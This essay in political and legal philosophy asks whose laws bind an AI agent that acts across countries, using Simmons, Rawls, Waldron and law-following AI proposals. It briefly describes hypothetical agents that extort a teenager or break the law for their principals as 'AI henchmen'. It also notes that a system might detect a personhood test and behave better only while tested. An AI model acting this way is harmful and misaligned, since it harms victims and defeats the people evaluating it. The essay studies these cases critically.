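# Whose laws bind an AI agent that acts in many countries: the particularity problem

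## The particularity problem and the AI agent without a home state

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone on a computer, such as searching the web, writing and running code, sending messages and placing orders. Developers sell the same agent to customers in many countries and run it in whatever data centre has room. Most people assume that a human worker who does such tasks owes obedience to the law of the place where they live, but an agent doesn't live anywhere. Which country's laws it should follow is an open question for the courts and the companies that build agents. It raises an older question in political philosophy about why anyone owes obedience to one state in particular.

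In a hypothetical we can call the monitoring case, a firm in Texas sets an AI agent to track a former employee's public posts for six months. The company that developed the agent is in California, the agent runs on a server in Singapore, and the former employee lives in Germany. Texas and California share a federal government but have their own statutes, Singapore has its own law, and European Union law applies in Germany alongside German law. Unlike the agent, a human investigator doing the same job would be based in one of these places.

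### Political obligation and the particularity requirement

A political obligation is a moral duty to obey the laws of a state because they are its laws. Murder would be wrong even if it were legal, so people have a reason not to commit it that doesn't depend on the state. A political obligation would give them a further reason, and it would also apply to laws they think are mistaken. Philosophers call this feature content independence. *Which State Should You Obey?*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the example of people who know that some prisoners are innocent but still work through the courts instead of trying to break them out.

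Such a duty can give way to stronger considerations. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) describes a doctor who has promised to speak at a dinner, but then an epidemic strikes a nearby town. The doctor still has the obligation to speak but ought to break it. A theory of political obligation therefore identifies one reason among several, and does not settle what someone should do all things considered. Simmons asks where that reason could come from.

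Simmons starts from the common feeling that people who complain about their government must still obey its laws, in a way that they need not obey the laws of other countries. A theory of political obligation must explain why a person owes obedience to one state and not to every equally just state, which Simmons calls the particularity requirement. A general duty to support just governments doesn't meet this requirement, because it would bind a citizen of a just state to every other just government for the same reason that it binds her to her own. The Pomona notes give the example of an American who believes that she must obey the government of the United States and not Canada's, even if Canada's is as good or better, and a general duty towards just governments doesn't explain the difference.

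One obvious repair is to say that the duty concerns one's *own* just government. Simmons asks why its being one's own should matter. If it matters because the citizen has consented to it or accepted benefits from it, then consent or benefit grounds the obligation, and the principle about justice seems unnecessary. Another repair is to say that a person must support the just government in whose territory he happens to be. Simmons replies that all of a person's political obligations would then move to another country when he spent a month there with friends. Hardly anyone thinks that visitors and citizens owe a state the same things, and the difference is clearest in wartime, when nobody expects visiting foreigners to fight.

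The requirement thus favours theories based on a special relationship between a person and a state, such as a promise, consent or the acceptance of benefits. It is harder to meet for theories based on a natural duty, which everyone has towards everyone else without having promised or joined anything, although John Rawls and later Jeremy Waldron offered ways to tie such a duty to particular institutions. Simmons concedes that a theory is no worse for finding that only some residents of a state have political obligations, and this concession bears on machines.

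The particularity requirement works as a test of theories about human beings because nearly everyone agrees beforehand on the right result. A theory fails if it cannot show that the Canadian's state is Canada. There is no agreed result for the agent in the monitoring case, which holds no citizenship, grew up under no government and has consented to none. Anyone arguing about whose laws it should follow has to work out the answer as well as explain it, which makes the problem harder than the one Simmons posed.

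### Law-following AI

The problem became practical when lawyers proposed that AI agents should obey the law. The fullest version of the proposal comes from O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues in *Law-Following AI* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025). They start from an agent that is loyal to its principal, the person or body it acts for, and ask what it should do when the principal would profit from a crime. A law-following AI refuses illegal orders and avoids illegal means. The alternative, which they call an AI henchman, breaks the law whenever the gain to its principal is worth the risk. Employers of human staff rarely face such a clear choice, because employees have consciences and fear prison. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an independent analysis, traces the proposal's legal basis to the law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must still obey the law while serving someone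 else.

Language models can already read laws and reason about them, so O'Keefe and colleagues want to give agents a general disposition to comply rather than have engineers translate statutes into code. They do not insist that agents follow every law, and they care most about the core of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). They allow that an agent might sometimes take a legal risk, and they think their case is strongest where agents exercise government power.

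One of O'Keefe and colleagues' illustrations begins much as the monitoring case does. An agent working for a gang sees a teenager in an online chat boasting of his gains in cryptocurrency. It connects his pseudonymous email address with his real name, gathers what it can from data brokers and social media, and then extorts him. In the footnotes they list the American offences involved, and they assume for ease of analysis that everything happens within the jurisdiction of the United States. That is reasonable in a first article, but it removes the problem of deciding which country's laws apply. None of the ten questions they list for further research addresses that problem. One is which laws an agent should have to follow, but they discuss it in terms of how important the laws are, with murder and the constitution mattering more than jaywalking. Another is how an agent should decide whether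 an act is illegal, and they find it intuitively more appealing that the agent should predict how a court would rule. In the monitoring case, an agent could predict the ruling of a court in Houston or of one in Berlin, and their suggestion gives it no reason to choose one over the other.

### What an agent owes and what people should build

Whether an AI agent has any political obligation, and to which state, is a separate question from which laws people should design it to follow. An engineer can have good reasons to make an agent observe German privacy law without believing that the agent morally owes Germany anything, just as a carmaker can fit a speed limiter without thinking that the car has duties. Doubts about the moral standing of AI systems are therefore no objection to the design proposal, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that attributing mental states to such systems is controversial.

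A legislature can place a legal duty on an entity without settling any moral question, and Simmons likewise separates institutional requirements from moral ones. The obligations of the people in the monitoring case are not in doubt in the way the agent's are. The firm's managers live in Texas and the developer's engineers live in California, and they keep whatever obligations they had before they switched the agent on.

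The philosophy still matters for design because designers need reasons to prefer one body of law to another, and the standard argument for building law-following agents supplies none. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a democratic society it is more legitimate to align an agent with the law than with values its developer chose, because a democratic process made the law. But democratic processes made both German and Texan statutes, so the argument lacks what Simmons calls particularity. It supports following the law over company policy, but it supports the laws of every democracy equally.

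### Two ways for an AI to break the law

No one can design an agent to avoid illegal acts unless it makes sense to call an AI's act illegal. Present law addresses persons, and AI agents are not legal persons. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) repeats a comparison from an earlier piece, that saying AI agents should follow the law is a bit like saying cows should. O'Keefe calls this the Law-Grounding Problem and distinguishes two solutions.

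On the *actual approach*, the law imposes duties on AI agents themselves. *Law-Following AI* proposes to make them "legal actors", entities that have legal duties even if they have no rights. If a legislature did this, an AI could violate the Sherman Act (the American antitrust statute) in the same sense that a human can. On the *fictive approach*, the agent's legal status doesn't change, and "that AI violated the Sherman Act" is shorthand for saying that the AI did something that would have violated the Act if a human had done it.

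The fictive approach is easy to adopt and fits the way people already talk. It also has a respectable precedent in the treatment of immunity, where a king whom no court can try may still act unlawfully, in the sense that his act would have legal consequences if he were not immune. O'Keefe still prefers the actual approach, at least in some cases, mainly because agents may soon act in ways no human can. They might copy themselves and delegate work to the copies, or deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would then have to imagine a human doing the same. The fictive test also could not apply to a law written only for AI agents, since no human could break it. Finally, some scholars want to hold principals liable for their agents in the way employers are liable for the wrongs of their employees, which requires that the agent itself has committed a wrong.

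O'Keefe does not ask where the imagined human is. The fictive test has no answer until someone specifies this, because an act is illegal only under the law of some state, though this is an inference from the definition and not O'Keefe's own claim. Whether a person may record someone's public posts for half a year on a former employer's behalf depends on Texan and American federal law if the human is in Texas, and on German and European law if the human is in Germany. Suppose the tracking is lawful in Texas and unlawful in Germany. Then whether the agent has done something that would be illegal for a human depends on where one imagines the human, even though the agent's own conduct is the same in both cases.

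The test's wording is good enough for most purposes, but it does not settle whose law applies. *Law-Following AI* speaks of actions that would be illegal "if done by a human in the same situation", and it quotes a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI that compares a model with "similarly situated persons". A person's situation includes a location, and the agent's location is one of the things in dispute. In the monitoring case, one could place the human beside the server in Singapore or beside the user in Texas, but either choice decides whose law applies before the test begins. Even then the answer may be incomplete, because states sometimes apply their laws to what people do from abroad.

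The actual approach does somewhat better on this point. An actual duty comes from some legislature, and legislatures and courts can specify a law's scope. But the approach works one state at a time. If Germany made AI agents legal actors and Singapore did not, the agent in the monitoring case would have duties under German law but, like the cow, would still have none under Singaporean law.

Legislators have begun to use fictive wording. California's SB 53, a September 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Part of its definition of that risk, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), concerns a model that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The definition covers only incidents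 that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, and it does not specify which jurisdiction's criminal law applies to the imagined human. The omission probably does little harm, since mass murder is a crime everywhere and a Californian court could apply Californian law.

New York's drafting history shows that a legislature can fill the gap. The earlier bill in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* referred to a crime "specified in the penal law", which places the imagined human under New York's own code. The amending text from the New York State Senate instead lists murder, assault, extortion and theft, as California does. According to the law firm Wiley's notice *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A list like this suits offences on which legal systems broadly agree. They agree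 much less about reading and storing a stranger's public posts, and about much of the ordinary work that firms give to agents.

### The candidate places

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on designing AI systems to operate in accordance with law, raises the question of jurisdiction, a state's legal power over a person or an act. In one approach it describes, which is close to the fictive one, an agent would follow the rules that would apply if it were a human actor, whether or not those rules in fact apply to it. The survey notes that someone must determine which country's or region's laws these are, and it lists the options. Applied to the monitoring case, the options are as follows.

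| Candidate place | In the monitoring case |
|---|---|
| Where the agent operates | Open to dispute |
| Where its servers are | Singapore |
| Where its developer is | California |
| Where its deployer or user is | Texas |
| Where the people affected are | Germany |

The top row helps less than it seems to, because where the agent operates depends on what "operating" means. It operates in Singapore if operating means computing, in Texas if it means receiving instructions and delivering results, and perhaps in Germany if it means watching someone. The deployer, which puts the system to work, and the user, who gives it a task, share a row because both are in Texas here, but a firm in Texas might deploy an agent that its staff in Mexico use.

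Kolt and colleagues also ask who may choose from the list, and name legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. The answer could affect which law is chosen, since a user in Texas who could choose freely would have little reason to pick German law. Courts already have choice-of-law rules for disputes connected with several legal systems. Kolt and colleagues suggest that an agent could apply similar rules, using location data, information about the user and any contract that names a governing law. They present these as options and don't argue that any one of them is right.

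In one of Kolt and colleagues' case studies, a user asks an AI system to identify who runs some anonymous social media accounts, using only public information, and the system's standing instructions tell it to "respect privacy". Because the instruction is vague, they recommend that the system interpret it as a lawyer would, by looking at similar precedents and at the instruction's purpose. But precedents belong to legal systems, and courts in different countries may define the limits of privacy differently, so the agent would first need to know which country's precedents to use.

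### No law or too many

An answer to the question of whose laws bind an AI agent can go wrong by leaving the agent with no state's law to follow, or by binding it to the laws of so many states that it can hardly act.

Theories that base the duty to obey on a special relationship with a state tend to imply that an agent owes obedience to no state if it has neither consented to one nor accepted one's benefits as a member. Simmons's concession makes this a respectable conclusion in philosophy, and extortion would still be impermissible, since there are reasons against it that do not depend on any state. The legal position today is similar, because the agent has no legal duties to breach outside the few places where a statute might say otherwise. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) warns against taking much comfort from that. It describes a start-up whose founder sets one agent to scrape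 websites and another to search patent databases, with no human watching. Whatever the agents' legal status, their behaviour will either conform to the law or violate it, and in that sense they are already subjects of law in fact.

An empty result also leaves little for outsiders to check. Agents connect to tools and to one another through shared technical protocols. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), these protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. The operator of a website in Germany that receives the agent's requests cannot tell from the protocol whose rules the agent is trying to follow.

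General principles tend to err the other way, by binding the agent to too many states' laws. A duty to support just institutions covers all just institutions, so if it applies to the agent at all, it seems to bring in Texas, California, Singapore and Germany together. A fictive test that leaves the human's location open has the same effect, because some imagined human somewhere would be breaking a law. A cautious designer might have the agent obey every prohibition in force at any of the candidate places. That may be tolerable for one task with four places, but over millions of tasks the agent would end up refusing whatever any connected state forbids, including criticism of a government. Caution also fails when one law requires what another forbids. If a Texas court ordered the firm's agent to hand over everything it had collected, and German law forbade the disclosure, the agent could not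 satisfy both by refusing.

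## The view that everyone owes support to just institutions

The American philosopher John Rawls made the best-known attempt to base political obligation on a duty that everyone has. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that people have a natural duty of justice to support and comply with "just institutions that exist and apply to us", and to help set up just institutions where they are missing, as long as this places little burden on them. Rawls had earlier relied on fair play, the idea that people who accept the benefits of a shared scheme must do their part in it. He gave that up as a general account of political obligation because most people are born into a state and never voluntarily accept its benefits.

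Assuming for now that an AI agent can have duties, a duty that needs no consent seems to suit it, since it has consented to nothing. In the monitoring case, Texas, California, Singapore and Germany may all have reasonably just institutions, so the agent's duty depends on which of those institutions "apply" to it, but Rawls doesn't explain what "apply" means.

### What it takes for an institution to apply to someone

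Simmons uses an invented organisation to test what it means for an institution to apply to someone. Some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, creates jobs and pays unemployment benefits out of its members' dues, all with perfect fairness. It then expands eastward and sends Simmons a request for dues. The Institute applies to him in a weak sense, because it is for philosophers and he is one, but he thinks he owes it nothing. If fitting a description were enough, any fair-minded group could bind strangers by writing a rule that described them.

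Simmons then makes the Institute more like a state by imagining that social pressure has driven all philosophers onto a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the Institute enforces rules against plagiarism and bad logic with a squad of "hard-nosed Kantians". Children born there count as philosophers until they renounce the contemplative life and leave. The Institute's rules now apply to them because of where they live, as a state's laws do, and they benefit from the Institute. He still thinks they have no duty to it, because being born there isn't something they did.

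In Simmons's terms, an institution applies strongly to someone who has consented to its rules, held office in it or knowingly accepted substantial benefits from it. Simmons agrees that such a person has an obligation, but it comes from the consent or acceptance rather than from the institution's justice. So if Rawls uses "apply" in its weak or territorial sense, no duty to comply follows, and if he uses it in its strong sense, the duty is no longer natural. Simmons leaves Rawls with a general duty to support just institutions wherever they are. A nearby institution is merely a convenient place to start, just as someone who wants to help people in need may start with a neighbour.

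In the monitoring case, which institutions apply to the agent depends on which of these senses is meant. Any of the four legislatures could make its law apply weakly by passing a statute that describes the agent. Singapore, where the server is, is the best candidate in the territorial sense. No institution applies to the agent strongly. If Simmons is right, the agent has no special duty to any of the four, and at most a general duty to support them all.

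### Waldron's insiders and outsiders

The fullest reply to Simmons is *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993), by the New Zealand legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. It begins with a case that theories of consent and fair play cannot explain. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour and killed an activist. The bombing would have been wrong whatever the law said, but Waldron thinks it was also wrong of French officials to hinder the police investigation afterwards and press for the agents' release. Those officials had promised New Zealand nothing and had probably never benefited from its laws. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere, even those that have nothing to do with them.

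Waldron still has to explain why New Zealanders have a special duty to New Zealand. He gives the example of a father who cuts a cake into equal slices for his five children. A boy watching over the fence objects that "to each an equal amount" entitles him to a slice too. The father replies that his principle covers only his own children, which may be fair if the boy's parents have already served cake next door. Waldron calls such a principle range-limited, meaning a principle of justice for a certain set of people.

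A state needs a better reason than a father does for leaving people out, and Waldron takes one from Immanuel Kant. People who cannot avoid living side by side will come into conflict over the same resources. Even if they all mean well, they will disagree about what is just, and the disagreement may turn violent. They therefore have a duty to enter a common legal order. They cannot wait until every possible conflict has arisen, so they should begin with their neighbours. The limits of this order are provisional, and people must extend it as they come into contact with others further away.

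An institution that administers a range-limited principle needs different things from different people. Waldron imagines one that divides a fund equally between two claimants. The claimants must take no more than their shares and must accept the officials' ruling if they disagree about what an equal share is. Everyone else need only refrain from sabotaging the arrangement. Waldron defines insiders as the people whose claims the institution exists, in part, to treat justly, so the claimants are insiders and everyone else is an outsider. New Zealand's tax and welfare offices exist partly to treat New Zealanders fairly, so they "apply" to New Zealanders in a way that they don't to the French. This difference does not depend on anyone's consent, and Waldron takes it to answer the first half of Simmons's dilemma.

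Not every body that announces a plan to do justice can claim people in this way. Waldron sets three tests:

- **Justice.** The organisation must be just in how it works and in the principles it applies.
- **Effectiveness.** It must be able to do justice in its territory. Nobody has a natural duty to support a lost cause, such as a hopeless insurgency.
- **Legitimacy.** There must be a good reason to recognise this organisation and not a rival. Usually it is enough that one state is dominant and unchallenged, and where there are rivals, popular support can decide between them.

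Consent also matters to the test of legitimacy, but in a different way. A majority's support determines which institution people have a duty to respect, and this duty applies even to those who voted against the institution and to foreigners who had no vote.

Waldron can now answer the example of the Institute. Its internal workings are fair, but justice does not require anyone to provide special benefits for philosophers, so a philosopher may decline to pay. He then supposes that the Montanans had instead founded an institute for homeless people, that justice entitled the homeless to more than they were getting, and that no other organisation was dealing with the problem. He accepts that strangers might then have to send a cheque. He grants that this seems counterintuitive, but suspects that the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice rather than a fault in the theory.

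Pomona College's *Obey the Just States?*, a set of course notes on the article, contains an objection Simmons might make, that a principle such as "one person, one vote" covers only citizens because states wrote it that way. If states write the limited principles and then demand obedience as their administrators, they look much like the Institute. Waldron can partly answer this, because his Kantian argument implies that the limits should depend on who comes into conflict with whom. But actual borders often result from wars and treaties, and the objection is stronger the further they depart from the pattern of conflict.

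### The agent as an outsider everywhere

The former employee in the monitoring case is an insider in Germany, and the firm's managers are insiders in Texas. The agent is not an insider anywhere by Waldron's definition, because it has no income, property or liberty that officials could treat fairly or unfairly.

Waldron uses a looser wording when he first introduces range-limited principles, where he includes anyone to whose "conduct, claims, and/or interests" a principle is meant to apply. A privacy law is meant partly to restrain people who watch others, so on this wording the agent could be an insider in Germany and in every other country with a similar law. The two wordings usually give the same result for human residents, because the same state usually deals with both their conduct and their claims, but not for software that acts and has nothing to claim. The narrower wording fits Waldron's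 argument better, because insiders have reason to accept a ruling that weighs their claims along with everyone else's, and an agent without claims lacks that reason.

An outsider still has duties. The agent may not destroy evidence that a German court has ordered the firm to keep, or help a manager prepare false testimony for an investigator in Singapore. Waldron also thinks an outsider does wrong by upsetting a just arrangement between two insiders, and he compares this to inciting someone to break a contract. If a German data broker had a duty to the former employee to keep his records private, an agent that talked the broker into releasing them would breach its own duty as an outsider. It is much harder to see how reading his public posts from abroad undermines any German institution. The outsider's duty rules out some things the agent might do while monitoring him, but it probably doesn't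 settle whether the agent may monitor him.

Waldron deals with cross-border disputes in his footnotes. If a French company temporarily does business in New Zealand, the rules of private international law decide which country's courts may hear a dispute about it. If a New Zealand court hears the case and decides it justly, the company must accept the ruling as a local would. In the same way, a German court with jurisdiction could bind the Texan firm. But this answer comes from the choice-of-law rules, and the theory gives no independent reason to prefer one country's law. Waldron chose France and New Zealand as examples partly because each country's courts seldom rule on the rights of people living in the other. He could treat such disputes as exceptional, but they may be routine for an agent with customers in many countries.

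The test of legitimacy has a similar problem. Only one organisation can be legitimate for a given territory or set of claims. All four places may have legitimate institutions for their own territory, but the dispute is between a firm in Texas and a man in Germany, and none of those institutions is the obvious one to settle it. According to Kant's argument, people should extend the legal framework to cover both parties. This gives states a reason to agree on common rules, but until they do, it does not favour any of the existing laws.

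### Living side by side

Other followers of Kant have tried to draw a more definite answer from the idea of living side by side. Luo (2018), in *Political obligation as a moral necessity*, argues that people who cannot avoid dealing with one another need common laws in order to respect each other's rights, and so each owes the others obedience to those laws. In this "proximity principle", proximity can mean physical nearness or a legal relationship, and which one it means matters a great deal for an AI agent.

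Simmons takes it to mean physical nearness and asks how near is near enough. Is it ten miles, fifty, or the other side of a river? Yanbian, on China's border with North Korea, shows the difficulty. Many of its residents are ethnic Koreans who speak Korean and do business across the border. They live far closer to North Koreans than to the people of Hainan, thousands of miles away, but hardly anyone would conclude that they should obey North Korean law.

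Luo therefore proposes a juridical version, in which the law determines who counts as living together. A landowner near the Mexican border who refuses to pay American property tax harms a taxpayer in Hawaii but not a Mexican a few miles away. The juridical version also allows a person to owe obedience to more than one state. A Dutch traveller in the United States remains subject to Dutch law because of her nationality and is also subject to American law because of where she is.

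On the physical version, the agent belongs in Singapore, where it may have no dealings with anyone. The juridical version does little better. An agent has no nationality, so it lacks the connection that the Dutch traveller keeps abroad. Its only legal connections are to the state where it is located and to any other state that chooses to extend its law to the agent. If legal reach creates proximity, the agent could become an insider in every state that passes a statute about it. This is close to the weak application that Simmons rejected.

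Luo answers the Institute example by pointing out that someone who ignores the Institute's rules wrongs nobody, whereas people who live together without a common law will inevitably wrong one another. This is a good defence of states in general, and it explains why some law should govern the firm and its former employee, but not why that law should be German or Texan. Kant's argument also concerns people who *cannot avoid* each other. People don't choose the country they are born into, but the firm in Texas chose to track a man in Germany, and the developer could have rented a server somewhere else. If proximity created the agent's duties, the companies that use it could change those duties by moving it.

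### Dropping the demand for a single state

The difficulty may lie in the particularity requirement rather than the natural duty. Luo distinguishes a strong form of the requirement from a weak one. The strong form, which Luo attributes to Simmons, requires a theory to explain political obligation through citizenship. Luo thinks this is a mistake, because a woman who has lived abroad for most of her life without becoming a citizen still owes obedience to the law where she lives. The weak form requires only some explanation of why a person owes obedience to the state we call hers, and citizenship is one of several possible explanations.

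Luo adds that a failure to identify the right state would not cancel the obligation. The duty to return property to its owner holds whether or not Adam has stolen Bob's wallet; the theft only settles who must return what to whom. Political obligation has the same structure: everyone must obey the law of their own reasonably just country, Chuck's country is the United States, and so Chuck must obey American law. For the agent, nobody can supply the middle step, which identifies its country. The general rule may be sound, but the agent can't use it to decide what to do without a fact that makes some country its own.

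Walton (2022), in *Political Obligation and the Need for Justice*, would give up the particularity requirement altogether. Simmons bases it on the widespread belief that citizens have a special bond with their own state. But Simmons distrusts the widespread belief in a duty to obey the law, because rulers gain from teaching it. Walton replies that rulers also gain from the belief in a special bond, so Simmons should distrust it equally. Without the requirement, a person can owe obedience to several institutions at once. When these duties conflict, Walton says, the person must decide what to do all things considered, as with any other conflict between moral principles.

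This makes it much less awkward to hold that the agent has duties to all four places. In most tasks their laws will not conflict, and the agent can comply with all of them. When they do conflict, for example because a Texas court orders a disclosure that German law forbids, Walton's view leaves the decision to whoever is judging the case and offers no ranking of states. A dual citizen may face such a conflict once or twice in a lifetime, but a widely used agent could face one every day. Its developer would want it to decide similar cases the same way, which requires some kind of rule.

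A further practical problem is that the natural duty extends only to institutions that are just enough, and Rawls says little about how just that is. Walton suggests that a state qualifies if keeping its institutions is more likely to promote justice than replacing them or having none. This test is sensible for a citizen judging one government. But to apply it to an agent, a developer would have to judge the government of every country where the developer has customers, and many of those governments would dispute the result.

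### Rescue and the cost of obedience

Christopher Heath Wellman starts from the duty to rescue, which requires people to save a stranger from serious danger when they can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. He argues that life without a state is dangerous for everyone, that only a state can remove the danger, and that a state needs general obedience to function. Each person's obedience is then a fair share of a collective rescue. In *Political obligations in a sea of tyranny and crushing poverty*, Maltais describes Wellman as the strongest proponent of the natural duty theory.

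The usual objection is that the people in the greatest danger generally live in other countries, so if rescue is what matters, citizens of a safe and well-ordered state ought to send their resources to people in failing ones. Massimo Renzo argues that Wellman's account therefore gives no special weight to domestic interests and cannot justify to citizens the particular system they share. Maltais agrees that natural duty theories require sending resources abroad but does not think this defeats them. He thinks fellow citizens can owe one another obedience, provided their state also makes a meaningful effort to secure essential goods for needy outsiders.

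The duty of rescue has little bearing on the monitoring case. German public order will survive whether or not the agent reads the former employee's posts, and he isn't in the kind of peril from which states rescue people. The duty would matter more if firms used agents in a country whose courts and police were barely working. The agent's strongest duties would then be to the most fragile places it dealt with, which may not be places where it has a server or a customer.

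Another criticism is that a natural duty may be too weak to support what states require. Rawls's duty to help people in need holds only if the helper can avoid excessive risk or loss. Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, points out that obeying a state can demand far more. Citizens pay taxes for life, and some die in wars. If the duty to comply has the same limit, it can't require such sacrifices. Klosko considers whether a stronger duty would pass Rawls's own test, in which people choose moral principles without knowing what position they will have in society. He thinks they would accept such a demanding duty only towards a government that gave them essential benefits, such as security. But then only the people who receive those benefits have the duty, and they owe it to the fellow citizens who help provide them. Klosko concludes that a duty strong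 enough to require these sacrifices isn't natural, and he returns to a version of fair play.

This problem is serious for Rawls but less serious for an AI agent. An agent pays no income tax and cannot die for its country. It gives up nothing of its own when it declines an unlawful task, so even a weak duty might be enough to make it comply. The firm loses the information it wanted, but Rawls's limit protects the person who has the duty, and it isn't clear that a loss to the agent's principal should count. Klosko's positive argument is harder to extend to software, which doesn't need a police force or an army in the way that people do.

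### Whether an AI can have a natural duty

The argument so far assumes that an agent can owe something. Rawls writes that natural duties hold between people as "equal moral persons", which seems to exclude a computer program. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that the phrase need not exclude one. They use the account of personhood in Rawls's later book *Political Liberalism*, where a person is anyone with two capacities, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires sentience, the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad.

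A person with a sense of justice understands principles of justice, applies them to cases and acts *from* them, rather than just happening to comply. A machine without an inner life may seem unable to do the last of these. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls included this requirement to exclude people who cooperate only while it suits them and will defect when the balance of power changes. On this reading, a committed citizen differs from such people because she would keep to the principles even when breaking them would benefit her. A system could be reliable in this way without feeling anything.

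Researchers can also test for it more directly in a machine than in a human. They could put the same system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it respects the rules both times. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a system might recognise the test and behave better than it otherwise would. This is a weakness in the proposal, because the test is meant to catch strategic systems.

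They do not think today's AI agents have either capacity, and they expect developers would have to build both in deliberately. They also doubt that a model running for only a few minutes could be a person, since a person exercises both capacities over a lifetime. The agent in the monitoring case is a better candidate than a chatbot that answers one question, because it works for six months and presumably remembers what it has done. It would still need stable commitments.

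*Artificial Persons* is about *Political Liberalism* and suggests that some of its arguments would probably fail for *A Theory of Justice*, where the natural duty of justice appears, so applying it to that duty is an extrapolation. Still, Rawls's two capacities, for a conception of the good and for a sense of justice, match Waldron's roles of insider and outsider rather well. Someone with a conception of the good has aims that others can help or hinder, and so, like an insider, has claims for an institution to treat fairly. A sense of justice is enough to understand why one should not obstruct a court. An agent with a reliable sense of justice and no aims of its own would not be a full person in Rawls's sense, but it might be able to carry out an outsider's duty. It would then have a duty not to sabotage any just state, without owing any of them the wider obedience of a resident.

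Even if no AI ever has a natural duty, the people in the monitoring case do. The managers in Texas and the engineers in California are outsiders to German institutions, but on Waldron's argument they still have a duty not to undermine those institutions, whether in person or through software. It would be as wrong for a manager to have the agent mislead a German court as to mislead the court herself.

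## The view that an agent is bound by the law of those it serves

Consent, fair play and membership of a community each tie a person to a particular state, whereas a duty to support every just state does not. An AI agent seems to have no such tie, but the people who use it usually do, and perhaps it is bound by the laws that bind them.

### Consent

Someone who swears an oath of citizenship promises to obey one state and no other, so express consent easily meets the particularity requirement. Express consent also covers all of that state's laws. Klosko (2004), in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation*, points out that a person who joins a community on John Locke's terms agrees to accept whatever the majority legitimately decides, including laws that don't benefit her. But few people have ever taken such an oath. Locke also counted residence as tacit consent, though Klosko thinks a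 careful version of that argument also covers too few people.

Simmons accepts that most people are not bound in this way. According to Senor's summary in *What If There Are No Political Obligations?*, Simmons holds that naturalised citizens who promised to obey have an obligation that their native-born neighbours lack. On this view, most of those neighbours owe their own government nothing that they don't owe every other just government.

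If a developer trains an AI agent to declare at the start of every task that it accepts the authority of German law, the agent has not consented to that law. Consent creates an obligation because the person could have refused, and here the developer has settled the answer in advance. The developer could just as easily train another copy, for another market, to accept the authority of Texas. The declaration may still amount to a promise by the developer.

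### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart proposed the principle of fair play in 1955. He argued that when people restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. The principle is most convincing where people choose to take the benefit. In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko (2020) gives the example of Alice, who goes to her neighbours' potluck supper and eats their food without bringing a dish.

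Nobody chooses to receive national defence in this way. Klosko argues that merely receiving such a benefit can still create an obligation if the benefit is worth the burden it places on recipients, is indispensable to a satisfactory life, and comes from a scheme that shares benefits and burdens fairly. His examples also show how the principle ties a person's obligation to one particular state. Community C defends Anne, so she owes its members a contribution. Ben lives outside the protected area and owes them nothing comparable. Carl lives in D-land, which has its own defences, so he owes his contribution to the people of D-land.

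Simmons, John Horton and Leslie Green all think Klosko is really relying on a natural duty to provide essential goods to everyone. Klosko replies that such a duty would apply to Ben as much as to Anne, yet the members of C would have a much stronger complaint against Anne if neither contributed.

An AI agent fails Klosko's second condition, at least if it has no welfare. Singapore's police protect the data centre where the agent in the monitoring case runs, and the agent could not work without electricity, but these services benefit the data centre's owner, the developer and the customers. If an AI system did have welfare, fair play might tie it to whichever state protected its hardware, but only until the developer moved the system to another country.

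### Association

Ronald Dworkin, in *Law's Empire* (1986), compares political obligation to the obligations of family and friendship, which people often have without agreeing to them. He thinks a group's practices create such obligations if its members treat the obligations as special to the group and as owed by each member to every other. The practices must also express concern for each member's welfare, and equal concern for all. A state can meet these conditions if its citizens treat their law as a coherent set of principles that they share, and not just as a series of bargains. Its members then have a duty to obey its law, just as a person has duties to her friends that she doesn't have to equally pleasant strangers.

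Dworkin's conditions concern the group's practices more than its members' feelings, so an agent's lack of feelings might not exclude it from membership. The larger obstacle is that no state treats AI agents as members whose welfare matters equally. A state could begin to do so, but an agent that works in fifty countries would need to join one of them or belong equally to all fifty.

### Inheriting the principal's duties

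These theories can still help if the agent takes its duties from its principal. The managers in the monitoring case can't escape whatever ties them to Texas and the United States by delegating the job. A manager who may not break into the former employee's email also may not pay a hacker or tell an AI agent to do it. The agent should therefore follow the law that its principal has to follow.

This proposal meets the particularity requirement indirectly, through those the agent serves. It doesn't require software to have consented to anything, and it gives a definite answer for each task. The same agent could follow Texas law for a firm in Houston and, a minute later, Japanese law for a firm in Osaka. Its developer would not have to decide which of the world's governments are just.

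The law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, supports this view. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that an agent generally has authority to do only what the principal could lawfully do in person. This rule helps when instructions are vague. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make a million on a retail website, and asks what limits the instruction leaves unstated. The user's own legal duties supply some of them. She may not defraud customers, so the agent may not do so for her. Applying the user's duties to the agent also stops a firm from escaping a rule by replacing its staff with software.

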